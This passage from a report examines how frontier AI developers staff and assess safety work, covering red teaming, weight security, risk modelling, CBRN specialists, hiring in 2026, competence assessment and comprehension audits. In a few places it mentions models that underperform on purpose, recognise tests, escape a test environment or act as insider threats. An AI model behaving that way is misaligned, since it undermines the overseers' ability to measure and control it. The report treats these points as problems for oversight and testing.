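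Red teams in AI and in conventional cybersecurity have developed largely apart, and each lacks skills that the other has. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for weaknesses or exploiting its ordinary software. Companies may do more than they publish, so the real separation could be smaller. An attacker will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and a team that tests only the model will miss an unprotected database beside it.

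### Security staff

Much of security is identity management, or controlling which people and programs may use which systems, and for how long. If this is done badly, a contractor's account stays open after the contract ends, or a program that once needed to read the model's weights keeps that permission for years. A thief can then use that access instead of having to break in. Permission that people hold permanently, whether or not they need it that day, is called standing access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic has cut standing access to systems containing weights and customer data.

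Protecting weights also takes knowledge that an ordinary corporate security team may lack. Encrypting the file in storage isn't enough, because the computers that run the model, possibly thousands of them, have to load the weights in usable form. The file is very large, though, which makes it slow to steal over a limited connection. Copying a terabyte out of the company would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and about three months at one megabit a second. A security engineer who knows this will limit and watch outgoing traffic. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

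Insider-threat work starts at the hiring stage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and will probably continue to. Anthropic also warns in the filing that governments or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. A former counter-intelligence officer has probably seen both problems, which a software engineer could hardly be expected to notice.

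Incident response means containing an intrusion and finding out what happened. An untrained engineer who discovers a compromised machine may wipe it and reinstall everything. This gets the machine working again but destroys the evidence of what the intruder copied, so the company cannot tell whether its model weights were stolen.

The US government has tried to describe what security staff need to know about AI. NIST's NICE programme publishes the Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity, which it says provides a "common language" for describing cybersecurity work and what learners can do. The framework now includes AI security as a "competency area", which NIST (2024) defines as a cluster of knowledge and skill statements that can apply to many different jobs. The version 2.0.0 definition, given by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers securing AI against cyberattacks, keeping it adequately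 contained where people use it, and reducing the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent. NIST updated the area in December 2025 (*NICE Framework Components v2.1.0*, 2025).

The definition is surprisingly broad, since few descriptions of security work treat the software itself as a possible adversary. A developer could use the area as a syllabus or to find gaps in a team's skills. It would be less useful for deciding whether to trust a particular engineer with the model weights, because NIST calls its content "foundational" and defending a frontier developer against a capable state takes far more than foundational skill.

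### Risk managers and internal auditors

A risk manager who cannot model risk will tend to pass on the evaluators' score as if it were the risk. One who can model risk but handles uncertainty badly may be worse, because the result looks more scientific. Suppose that 100 people a year attempted an attack with four stages, and that their chances of getting through the stages were 50%, 20%, 10% and 30%. The expected number of successes would be 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3 a year. If an AI model doubled the chance at the third stage, it would double the total. But if the risk manager knows only that the third chance is between 2% and 30%, the total even without the AI model could be from 0.06 to 0.9, a fifteenfold range that reporting 0.3 alone would hide.

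The chance of success at each stage must also be estimated only for people who passed the previous stages. They are likely to be more capable than the average person who makes an attempt, so multiplying average success rates underestimates the overall chance of success. A good risk manager would know to ask the specialists for estimates for this group.

Risk managers need enough standing to challenge a release, which depends partly on whom they report to and partly on whether executives respect them. Without it, their doubts are recorded but don't affect the decision. Developers expect their technical specialists to speak to executives too. In Google DeepMind's *Chemist* job listing, the role includes briefing decision-makers and "directly influencing" whether a model is released. Such influence depends heavily on the individual, and a chemist on a 12-month contract may find it hard to acquire.

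Internal auditors need to gather evidence for themselves. If the company claims to have tested the final version of a model, the auditor should compare the version in the test records with the version on sale. Confirmation from the head of evaluations is not enough, because it only repeats the company's claim. Auditors must also know how little a small sample proves. If 20 of 400 test runs are faulty and the auditor checks 20 runs at random, there is about a one in three chance that the sample contains no faulty runs.

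Auditors can easily lose their independence in a company that is short of staff. The evaluation team will want help from an auditor who knows a lot about model testing, but an auditor who helps design the tests can no longer audit them properly.

### What specialists know about each kind of harm

A machine-learning researcher would be no better at judging a model's advice about viruses than the invented company's markers, who had never grown a virus. The researcher might also be alarmed by an answer that a virologist would recognise from an undergraduate textbook. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* listing covers misuse from planning and protocol design to procurement, troubleshooting and practical execution. Someone who had learned biology only from a computer would be weakest on the last three.

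In chemistry, the researcher is likely to pay too much attention to the names of chemicals. The danger is obvious when a request names a nerve agent, but only a chemist would notice that a question about an ordinary industrial compound concerns an ingredient for one. Chemists also know that a reaction that works with a gram of material in a good laboratory may not work with a kilogram in a makeshift one. Google DeepMind wants its chemist to have a doctorate in organic synthesis, the making of carbon-based compounds, and to understand the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

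Nuclear specialists know that much of the basic physics is public and that the main obstacle to making a bomb is obtaining the material. Without this knowledge, a researcher might worry about a model that explains nuclear fission well and overlook one that gives useful advice on acquiring a radioactive source. Anthropic prefers, but does not require, that its radiological and nuclear analyst understand where the real risk lies, including adversaries' intentions and how they acquire material. The best-informed people have often worked with classified information, so secrecy may prevent them from explaining why an answer worries them, or even from confirming that it is correct.

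Machine-learning researchers need the least help with assessing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because they write software themselves and can often check the model's work by running it. They may still overrate a model that solves hacking puzzles, because a real intruder has to stay inside a network for days or weeks while defenders look for signs of entry. An experienced penetration tester knows which actions would set off an alarm.

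A psychologist or an experienced survey researcher testing a model for manipulation would know that people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and that a change measured five minutes after a conversation may be gone in a month. Developers are probably tempted to do without such specialists because manipulation looks like a subject on which anyone can have an opinion. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists about psychosocial harms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) reports that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, and that most testing is in English. A team with these limits could miss a model that manipulates people effectively in Hindi.

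### Loss of control

Developers have no established profession from which to recruit specialists in loss of control. Virologists can draw on decades of cases and agreed methods, but specialists in loss of control have few cases to study, nearly all of them recent. Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk, which looks dated after the incidents of 2026. There is also little agreement yet about which test results are cause for concern.

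Most of the people who know the subject best work for AI developers or a few research groups, partly because studying it well requires access to the newest models. The specialists are therefore usually machine-learning researchers themselves, which makes it hard to bring in someone with different training who would question the team's assumptions.

The experience developers ask for reflects how young the field of AI safety is. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience from its biosafety specialist, but at least two years in AI safety from its mitigations researcher, whose work includes misalignment. Very few candidates would have eight years of experience in AI safety.

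Some older professions can supply part of the missing knowledge and skills. Sinha and colleagues compare a misaligned model with an insider threat, and people who investigate employees know how to limit the damage a trusted employee can cause. Accident investigators know how small failures combine, and psychologists who assess patients for faked symptoms have methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. However, these professions developed their methods on people or conventional machines. A model can run as a thousand copies at once and may recognise a test from its wording, so the methods would need testing on models before anyone relied on them.

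### A competence matrix for a biological evaluation

A competence matrix lists the tasks in a project, the skill each one requires, the level needed and who could do it. The one below is for the test in which a model advises a beginner whose virus culture has failed. "Independent" means the person can do the task alone and will notice when it goes wrong. "Lead" means they can also design the method and judge other people's work.

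| Task | Skill | Level | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which attacker and which stage of an attack the test represents | Risk modelling, knowledge of past attacks | Lead | Biosecurity analyst |
| Write the questions and the standard for a useful answer | Practical virology | Lead | Virologist with several years in the laboratory |
| Build and run the test software | Software engineering | Independent | Research engineer |
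| Bring out the model's full capability | Machine learning, elicitation | Lead | Machine-learning researcher |
| Contain the model and protect the questions | Network security, handling of sensitive information | Independent | Security engineer |
| Sort failures into refusals, software faults and wrong answers | Reading test records, some virology | Independent | Research engineer and virologist together |
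| Mark the answers | Practical virology | Independent | Two laboratory scientists working separately, with or without doctorates |
| Analyse the scores | Statistics | Independent | Statistician or experimental scientist |
| Estimate the effect on the risk of an attack | Risk modelling, estimation under uncertainty | Lead | Risk manager, with the virologist |
| Challenge the result and advise on release | Broad understanding of the tasks above, standing with executives | Lead | Chief risk officer or a senior deputy |
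| Check that the team did what it reported | Evidence-gathering | Independent | Internal auditor with no part in the test |

Seven or eight people could probably cover all of this, since one person can do several tasks. For instance, the virologist who writes the questions could also be one of the two markers. Only the auditor should have no other task in the table.

The row about sorting failures lists two holders because an engineer may not recognise a vague answer as a polite refusal, and a virologist may not know what the error codes mean.

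A matrix can also show that a company depends too much on one person. OpenAI's biosafety specialist would shape the questions and the standards for success, review the quality of red-teaming reports, turn the findings into judgements about risk and brief leaders when needed. Someone with eight years of experience may well do all of this competently, but if the specialist misunderstands how beginners fail, that mistake will affect the questions, the review and the briefing unless a second biologist is involved at some point.

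### Whom developers recruited in 2026

Anthropic had 32 openings in July 2026 for people to prevent misuse, in fields from explosives to financial scams, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). The company told Axios that it names the exact harm in each job title to help attract the right candidates. Of several posts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) asks for the deepest knowledge of weapons. An earlier Anthropic listing, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, combines nuclear expertise with machine learning.

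| Post | Knowledge of the harm | Other experience | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical weapons and explosives | Relevant doctorate; 5–8 or more years in chemical weapons or explosives defence | Turning technical knowledge into safety policy | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic, radiological and nuclear analyst | Degree in a physics or nuclear field, or relevant work | Content moderation or policy enforcement on a large platform | $245,000–285,000 |
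| Anthropic, nuclear researcher | Deep expertise in nuclear physics, engineering or security | Machine learning | $315,000–340,000 |
| OpenAI, biosafety red teaming | 8 or more years of technical CBRN work | Operations or programme management | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI, risk mitigations | None listed | 2 or more years in AI safety, 4 or more in research engineering | $295,000–445,000 |
| Google DeepMind, chemist | Doctorate in organic synthesis; 2 or more years of postdoctoral or equivalent work | First-author publications, or classified work instead | $166,000–244,000 |

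These requirements are less strict than they look. Anthropic requests a doctorate in its chemical weapons listing but sets the minimum education at a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification. Google DeepMind is sensibly willing to accept classified reports in place of publications, since some of the best-qualified chemists have spent their careers on work they cannot publish, though hardly anyone outside a government can check that work.

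The nuclear analyst's post is the most puzzling, because it requires experience of content moderation but only prefers expertise in nuclear defence or security. Anthropic may reasonably think that a first reader of suspicious conversations mainly needs speed and good judgement, and can pass difficult cases to a nuclear specialist, but this only works if the analyst can recognise them.

A job title is a poor guide to what a person knows. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that OpenAI had a job similar to the one Anthropic was advertising. Axios later described an OpenAI post for a researcher specialising in biological and chemical risks. If this was the listing for a frontier biological and chemical risks researcher, the two jobs were not very similar, because OpenAI asked for machine-learning engineers and required no biology or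 chemistry. Counting OpenAI's biologists by job title would then give the wrong number. A team that combined such an engineer with a biosafety specialist could be stronger than either alone.

Google DeepMind hires some specialists for fixed terms. The chemist's contract lasts one year, and the one advertised in its listing *Nuclear Engineer (2 year Fixed Term Contract)* lasts two. The engineer would write and run nuclear safety evaluations, which the listing compares to setting exams for students. Short contracts might suit scientists who want to return to a laboratory before their practical skills fade. But a chemist who needs six months to learn how models fail is fully useful for only half of a one-year contract.

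Security teams have recruited from the intelligence services. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, writes that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These people should know how a foreign service approaches and pressures an employee, which very few software companies have needed to know. Their experience is much weaker evidence that they can secure a computing cluster, so they complement security engineers but cannot replace them.

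Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to eSecurity Planet, as part of a company-wide security push that came before its transfers of staff to safety projects. Product engineers know the company's systems, so they can close old accounts, fix known flaws and remove unused permissions, probably faster than a newly hired expert could. They are much less likely to anticipate how a state-backed intruder would get in. A temporary transfer suits a backlog of repairs better than permanent tasks such as incident response, because the engineers take what they have learned with them when they return to their product teams.

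### How scarce these people are

Developers don't publish headcounts for the five groups of staff, and any total for the field would depend on whether it included, for example, content moderators and ordinary security engineers. Axios reports that Anthropic employs "hundreds" of people dedicated to safety. If that means 300, the 32 openings in July were roughly one vacancy for every nine safety staff. This is a lot of hiring, but it could reflect growth as easily as difficulty finding candidates.

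Job advertisements that seek two kinds of knowledge in one person are better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic calls expertise in both nuclear security and machine learning "a rare combination" and invites nuclear experts to apply even if they have yet to learn machine learning, as long as they are eager to. The salary for that post starts $30,000 above the top of the range for the chemical weapons specialist. At OpenAI, too, the mitigations researcher can earn far more than the biosafety specialist. These salaries suggest that developers have to offer more to attract people who understand models than to attract people who understand weapons. Pay is an imperfect measure of shortage, though, because a machine-learning researcher can get a high salary from any technology company, while a virologist's alternative may be a university.

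Legal restrictions shrink the pool of candidates further and may exclude excellent people from other countries. OpenAI limited its biological and chemical risks researcher job to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, because the work may involve technology under export control. Anthropic wanted its nuclear researcher to be able to work with classified information.

Most companies seem to rely on pairing people with different skills to get around the shortage. A virologist and an engineer who work closely together can do most of what the rare person with both skills could do, provided each learns enough to question the other. Developers may find it harder to train replacements, because the practical knowledge they need in biology and chemistry comes from years of laboratory work, and most developers don't have laboratories.

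Axios also notes that talent is going to private companies instead of government. In-house specialists, however good, cannot make a developer accountable to anyone else. Regulators and public testing institutes need their own virologists and nuclear engineers to check developers' work, and each one who joins a developer leaves fewer for them to hire.

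## How organisations assess competence

A company has to check that the people it hires can do the work, and that they can still do it a year later. Railways, chemical plants and other safety-critical industries have done this for decades, using a cycle of assessment that starts before hiring and sometimes ends with a person losing permission to do a job.

The fullest descriptions of the cycle are British. HSE's guidance on safety-related systems has 15 principles and follows the format of older railway guidance, whose 2016 version is the Office of Rail and Road's *Developing and maintaining staff competence*. Neither document was written with AI in mind, but most of the steps can be applied to it fairly easily.

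### One engineer in the cycle

Suppose the invented company wants to move a software engineer from a product team to its biology evaluations, where she will sort failed test runs into refusals, software faults and wrong answers.

A company has to define the task before it considers who should do it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells employers to list the activities in which a mistake could cause harm, and to ask how far each one relies on somebody's competence. They should then consider relying less on competence. For example, the test software could flag every run that hit its time limit, so that staff don't have to spot those runs themselves.

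HSE wants criteria that allow a clear-cut assessment, but Generowicz (2013), in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, reports that early users of competency-based assessments struggled to write specific and objective criteria. "Understands failed runs", for example, is too vague. A better criterion would require the person to categorise 50 old runs and match the categories chosen by experienced staff for at least 45 of them. Using many runs reduces the chance of passing by luck. Someone who is right only 80% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing this test, but would have a 38% chance of passing one that required nine out of ten.

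IEC 61508 helps to decide how strict the standard should be. It is the international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems, such as an emergency shutdown, working correctly. Its second edition, from 2010, requires competence of everyone with a defined activity, whereas the first had required it only of those who assess functional safety, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*. Part 1 of the standard lists the factors to consider. They include:

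- the person's responsibilities and how much supervision they need;
- how bad the consequences of a failure could be, and how reliable the system has to be;
- how new the design or its application is;
- how relevant their experience and qualifications are to these particular duties;
- their knowledge of the technology, of safety engineering and of the law.

IEC 61508 requires competence to be specified more rigorously when the technology is newer, whereas the EU Code of Practice accepts looser evidence of expertise where a field is young. Both positions make sense, because new technology makes mistakes more likely and conventional evidence scarcer. A company can satisfy both only by directly testing what people can do. This doesn't require everyone to be an expert. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* gives the example of a person who installs a pressure transmitter and has to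 be competent at that task.

The Office of Rail and Road wants companies to apply the same selection standards to outside recruits and existing staff. This is sensible because a company in a hurry is most likely to skip selection for people it already knows. To assess an engineer who applies, managers might interview her with a fixed set of questions, test her, or have her work beside an evaluator for a day or two.

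Railway training covers normal work before breakdowns and emergencies. An AI safety engineer trained this way would start with ordinary refusals and only later practise responding to a model that gets out of its test environment. HSE considers training alone insufficient because people also have to consolidate their skills through practice.

If she passes the assessment, the company authorises her to do specific work and records the activity, the standard, any restrictions, the assessor's name and an expiry date. Authority to sort written answers, for example, would not cover tests in which the model operates a computer. She might begin as a "supervised practitioner", a level in the *competency framework for independent safety assessors* from the IET, a British engineering institution. A practitioner can work alone, while an expert knows how systems have failed before and can handle novel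 situations. Both British guides say staff should be able to refuse work they have not been assessed as competent to do. The railway guidance adds that a refusal must not count against them, which is especially important shortly before a launch.

Supervisors also watch how employees perform. Railway managers combine planned checks with unannounced ones, and may listen to recordings of signallers talking to track workers. An AI company could do something similar with little extra work because it already keeps the test records. Each month, a colleague could re-sort 20 test runs that an employee had already sorted, without seeing the employee's answers.

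HSE explains why even competent people need reassessment. People begin a task unaware of what they can't do, learn their limits, become competent and eventually work by habit. They can then lose sight of their limits again, because they have picked up bad habits or because the work has changed. STFC's *Training and Competency Requirements* (2023), which covers safety systems at a British research body, sets a competence review before work starts and at least every five years. Such a long interval would work badly in AI, where an evaluator who last passed a review five years ago would have done so before ChatGPT existed. STFC also reviews operators after a major change, which is a better model for AI. An AI company could reassess its evaluators whenever it replaces its test software or a new model begins to fail in unfamiliar ways.

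If an engineer's colleagues start to disagree with many of her decisions, the company should suspend her authority until she passes the assessment again. It also has to find out what went wrong. HSE lists possible causes that retraining her would not fix, including commercial pressure to cut corners, poor supervision and unclear criteria. For example, if she had to sort 400 runs overnight before a launch, the company should look at its schedule first.

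These assessments depend on competent assessors, and HSE expects employers to assess them too. This is difficult in a young field, where nobody has yet assessed the people whose judgements define the right answers. The company could have three experienced evaluators sort the 50 reference runs separately, discuss their disagreements, and drop any runs they still disagree on. This is probably good enough, although dropping the disputed runs makes the test easier than the job.

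Frontier developers' job listings and safety frameworks show only the early part of this cycle, in which a company defines duties and sets requirements. No developer appears to have published a performance standard for evaluators, an expiry date for anyone's authority or an account of withdrawing that authority. They may well do some of this in private. When Anthropic temporarily moved product engineers to security work, a company following the railway approach would first have assessed each of them for the new tasks. Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether it did so.

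### Which selection methods predict performance

Psychologists compare selection methods by their validity coefficient, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as supervisors rate it. A coefficient of 0 means the scores are unrelated to performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful recent estimates of how well hiring tests predict job performance. Sackett and colleagues re-examined existing meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and concentrated on one statistical correction. A company sees the performance only of the people it hired, who mostly scored well, and this narrow range of scores makes a test look less predictive than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation between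 scores and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often adjusted it too far, because they took estimates of the narrowing from studies of job applicants and applied them to studies of existing employees, where there was usually much less narrowing to correct. Sackett and colleagues made the correction only where they had sound evidence for its size.

The table compares their estimates with those in Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, which recruiters relied on for two decades. Part of the fall comes from newer underlying studies rather than the correction. The last column converts the 2022 estimate into a chance, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

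| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Chance that someone in the top half of scores is in the top half of performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers mark the answers against a fixed scale, predict job performance best, but they explain only about 18% of the variation in it (a correlation of 0.42, squared). Companies that select well will still hire quite a few people who turn out to be mediocre, which is a good reason to keep observing staff after hiring them.

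Choosing candidates by years of experience is barely better than choosing at random. This raises doubts about Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code, which counts three years of relevant work as a qualification. The estimate mostly compares people who all knew enough to get the job, so it doesn't show that experience is worthless, or that a virologist needs no laboratory experience. It does suggest that organisations should give little weight to the difference between three years of experience and six.

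These averages come from ordinary jobs, and nobody seems to have published a validity study for AI evaluators. There may be too few evaluators for a precise study. If a developer followed 30 new evaluators and found a correlation of 0.4 between test scores and performance, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.66. The order of the top three methods therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one over another. A developer could reasonably use both a structured interview and a work sample, because someone who explains evaluations well may still miss a fault in a real one.

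### A work test for evaluators

The obvious work sample is to review a flawed evaluation. The company plants six faults in an evaluation with 200 biology questions. It then gives the candidate a short report, the test records and the marking key, and allows four hours to find the faults.

| Planted fault | Effect on the measured capability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks refusals as wrong answers | Too low | Critical |
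| A time limit cut off 30 runs | Too low | Critical |
| The team tested an older version of the model than the one it plans to release | Could be either | Critical |
| The marking key is wrong for three questions | Slightly too low | Lesser |
| The answers to 12 questions are on a public website | Too high | Lesser |
| The analysis treats repeated attempts at one question as separate questions | Score unaffected, but looks too certain | Lesser |

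Candidates get one point for finding a fault, one for stating its effect correctly and one for proposing a workable remedy. Critical faults count double, so the maximum is 27. Candidates lose a point for each false alarm, so that they don't gain by reporting everything as a fault. To pass, a candidate needs at least 15 points and has to find all three critical faults. Somebody who scores 21 but overlooks the wrong version of the model therefore fails, because a single critical fault could reverse a release decision, and finding errors in the marking key wouldn't make up for missing it.

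Two people should mark each answer separately, without seeing the candidate's name, and give points for any real fault the candidate finds, even if it was not planted. The company should try the test on its existing evaluators before fixing the pass mark. If its best evaluators score only 12, either the test is wrong or they lack the skills it is meant to measure. Giving candidates a second report with no serious faults would show whether they can also recognise sound work.

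The main weakness is that the company can plant only faults it has thought of. A team that has never considered whether its test questions are public will not plant that fault or hire for the ability to find it. Someone from outside the team should therefore design some of the faults.

AI models are making take-home tests harder to run. *Designing AI-Resistant Technical Evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes how Anthropic had to keep redesigning a take-home test for engineers who make its software run faster. Claude Opus 4 did better than most applicants in the time allowed, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best of them. An unsupervised take-home test could soon measure little more than access to a good model. But banning models altogether would make the test unrealistic, because evaluators will use them in their work. A company could have candidates do half of the test under supervision without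 AI and the other half with it.

Hume's account is unusually detailed. The UK AI Security Institute has mentioned a technical take-home test and a later interview about it in job advertisements, and METR has used work tests and trial periods. Neither appears to publish its scoring rules or any evidence that high scorers become better evaluators. They have good reason to keep the questions secret, but they could still publish how closely test scores correlate with later job performance.

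### Personal certificates

Personal certificates have existed for longer in functional safety than in AI. Generowicz, who holds one, thinks the main functional safety certificates are essentially evidence of training and knowledge, not of competence. For TÜV Rheinland's engineer certificate, one of several respected schemes he describes, candidates with an engineering degree and three years' experience typically take a three-day course and sit an examination on the fourth day. An examination can test whether someone can calculate how often a safety function will fail, but it can't practicably test whether they can judge how far to trust the failure data, write robust software or assess another person's competence.

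TÜV Rheinland's expert certificate is much more demanding. Candidates need at least ten years' experience and have to develop a complete course and examination of their own. However, developing a course tests the ability to teach the subject, and Generowicz notes that the holders are essentially people who run such courses.

The new AI certificates are more like ordinary examinations. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions on how AI works, the relevant laws and standards, and how organisations should govern its development and use. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, offers one certificate in AI audit and another in AI security management. Both also use multiple-choice questions, but they are open only to people who already hold a recognised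 professional qualification. The audit examination covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit techniques. The security examination covers governance, risk management, and AI technologies and controls.

HSE suggests several questions for an employer deciding how much weight to give a certificate. Did the holder take the examination straight after a course, when short-term memory would have been enough? Did it test skills in realistic situations? Does the examination's context match the employer's? For a frontier developer, the IAPP certificate does poorly on the last two. A holder should know what the AI Act requires of a provider, but may never have read the record of a failed test run. The ISACA certificates are somewhat better evidence because candidates must already hold another qualification, although that usually concerns conventional computer systems.

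Neither association appears to have published evidence that holders of these certificates do better work than similar people without them. The closest guide is the 0.40 figure for job-knowledge tests, which may be too high for the certificates because those tests usually covered the knowledge needed for one job. The certificates seem reasonable for internal auditors and compliance staff, who need to know the rules, but they are weak evidence that somebody can run evaluations or protect model weights.

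Some security certificates test practical skill. OffSec's OSCP gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another day to write a report. The exam doesn't resemble defending a large computing cluster, but holders have completed a difficult practical task under observation. AI evaluation has no well-known equivalent exam.

### When AI does part of the analysis

All these assessments assume that a piece of work shows what its author can do. That assumption is much weaker if an AI model wrote the first draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026), a theoretical paper on hazard analysis (listing the ways a system could cause harm), argues that AI assistance may also make the work itself worse.

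Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement. Current models are good with standards and documents, he argues, and much weaker on the last three. The "competence shadow" is what happens when a person starts from a model's draft and finds it harder to think of anything the draft left out. Siddique gives four reasons:

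- The draft frames the problem. If a model lists mechanical failures and collisions for a care robot, the engineer may never consider how somebody with dementia would react to it.
- Checking the draft uses up time that the engineer could have spent looking for omissions.
- Engineers doubt a hazard that they found and the model didn't, and sometimes drop it.
- Managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

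The model is simple when one person reviews the draft. Let *a* be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, *h* the share that the person would find working alone, and *r* the fraction of that ability which the person retains after seeing the draft. The share that they find together is then

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *h*

Siddique supposes that the AI finds 65% of the hazards and a person working alone finds 85%. He also supposes that framing leaves the person with 80% of their ability, only 30% of their effort goes into looking for omissions, they keep 70% of the hazards the AI missed, and they have 60% of the normal time. Multiplying these last four figures gives an *r* of about 0.10. Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65. An unaffected person would find about 30 of the remaining 35, but this person finds three. The total is 68, compared with 85 for the person working without AI.

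The threshold is the value of *a* at which the result equals *h*. Assistance lowers the quality of the analysis unless

*a* ≥ *h*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* × *h*)

With Siddique's numbers, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself, almost as many as the person. The paper gives the threshold as 74%, but this seems to be a mistake. An AI that found 74% would bring the total to 76%, well below 85%. The paper's threshold would be right if the person retained about half of their ability.

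Whether assistance helps therefore depends on *r*, which nobody has measured in safety engineering. Siddique says that his values are illustrative, but claims that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of them. This claim is too strong for the conclusion that assistance does harm, because an AI that finds 65% of the hazards improves the result if the reviewer retains more than about two-thirds of their ability. Siddique's estimate of a tenth also looks pessimistic, because he assumes that 30% of the effort finds 30% as many hazards, whereas most people find the easy ones early and spend the remaining time on a few hard ones. However, the hazards that the AI misses may be the hard ones, which the person would probably miss too.

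Siddique compares this way of working with three others, using the same figures for the person and the AI.

| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person reviews | 68% |
| The AI only formats documents and checks references | 84% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| A person works alone first, then asks the AI for gaps | 90% |

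Almost none of the 88% comes from the AI. If the AI's contribution is set to zero, the formula still gives 87.8%, because three people are doing the work. For one person and the AI, the formula gives 84%, which is less than for the person alone, even though adding a second list of hazards can't remove any from the first. The figures for the different ways of working are therefore not really comparable, and the table is not a sound basis for choosing between the last two.

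The closest evidence from real work is Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique. On a task outside the AI's abilities, consultants who used it performed 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. This shows that AI assistance can do harm, but not how often it would do so in hazard analysis. Siddique also cites a study in which only 19–37% of the hazard scenarios written by four leading models were valid. Newer models would very likely do better, which raises *a*, but people may defer more to a model that is usually right.

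Even without reliable numbers, working alone first seems a good rule for risk managers and evaluators. It takes little more effort than reviewing a draft carefully, and it leaves a record of what the person found unaided. Assessors need that record because they may not be able to tell from a hazard list whether the person thought it through or merely approved it.

### Comprehension audits

The same problem is larger in AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well than those who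 learned it without AI.

A proposal from October 2026 describes a kind of oral examination. Auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment, a change to a training method or a new dataset, and study its code and records. They call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. At least one of them must give an adequate answer on every important aspect of the work, and understanding they gained after the work was approved doesn't count.

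Contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, how the software behaves and the process they followed, but only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry could meet that requirement.

Suppose an AI model wrote the invented company's test software. An auditor might ask what happens to a run that reaches the time limit. If nobody on the team knows whether the software records it as a failure, the team doesn't understand how it got its score, and the contribution could fail the audit. The company would then have to pause any release that depends on that contribution until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its authority to release anything. Individuals are not supposed to be punished for a failure, for much the same reason that HSE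 warns against using competence monitoring to penalise staff.

Auditors would sample the work instead of examining all of it. If 10% of contributions would fail, auditing 22 at random gives a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding one with 22 audits and a 10% failure rate would drop to about 68%.

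Nobody has yet carried out a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues' own data cover the comments that people leave when they review code in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use and by 54% for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it doesn't measure what they understand. AI may not be the only cause, because comments also fell for changes without signs of AI use, although some of those programmers probably used it without leaving a trace. Practice inside frontier developers could also be quite different.

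A team could pass an audit despite having chosen a bad test, as long as it could explain the choice, because Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. The audits would complement work tests and observation. They would also check whether staff understand what they build, which the ISO/IEC 42001 certificates held by Anthropic and OpenAI do not cover. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes such understanding a condition of continuing the work.

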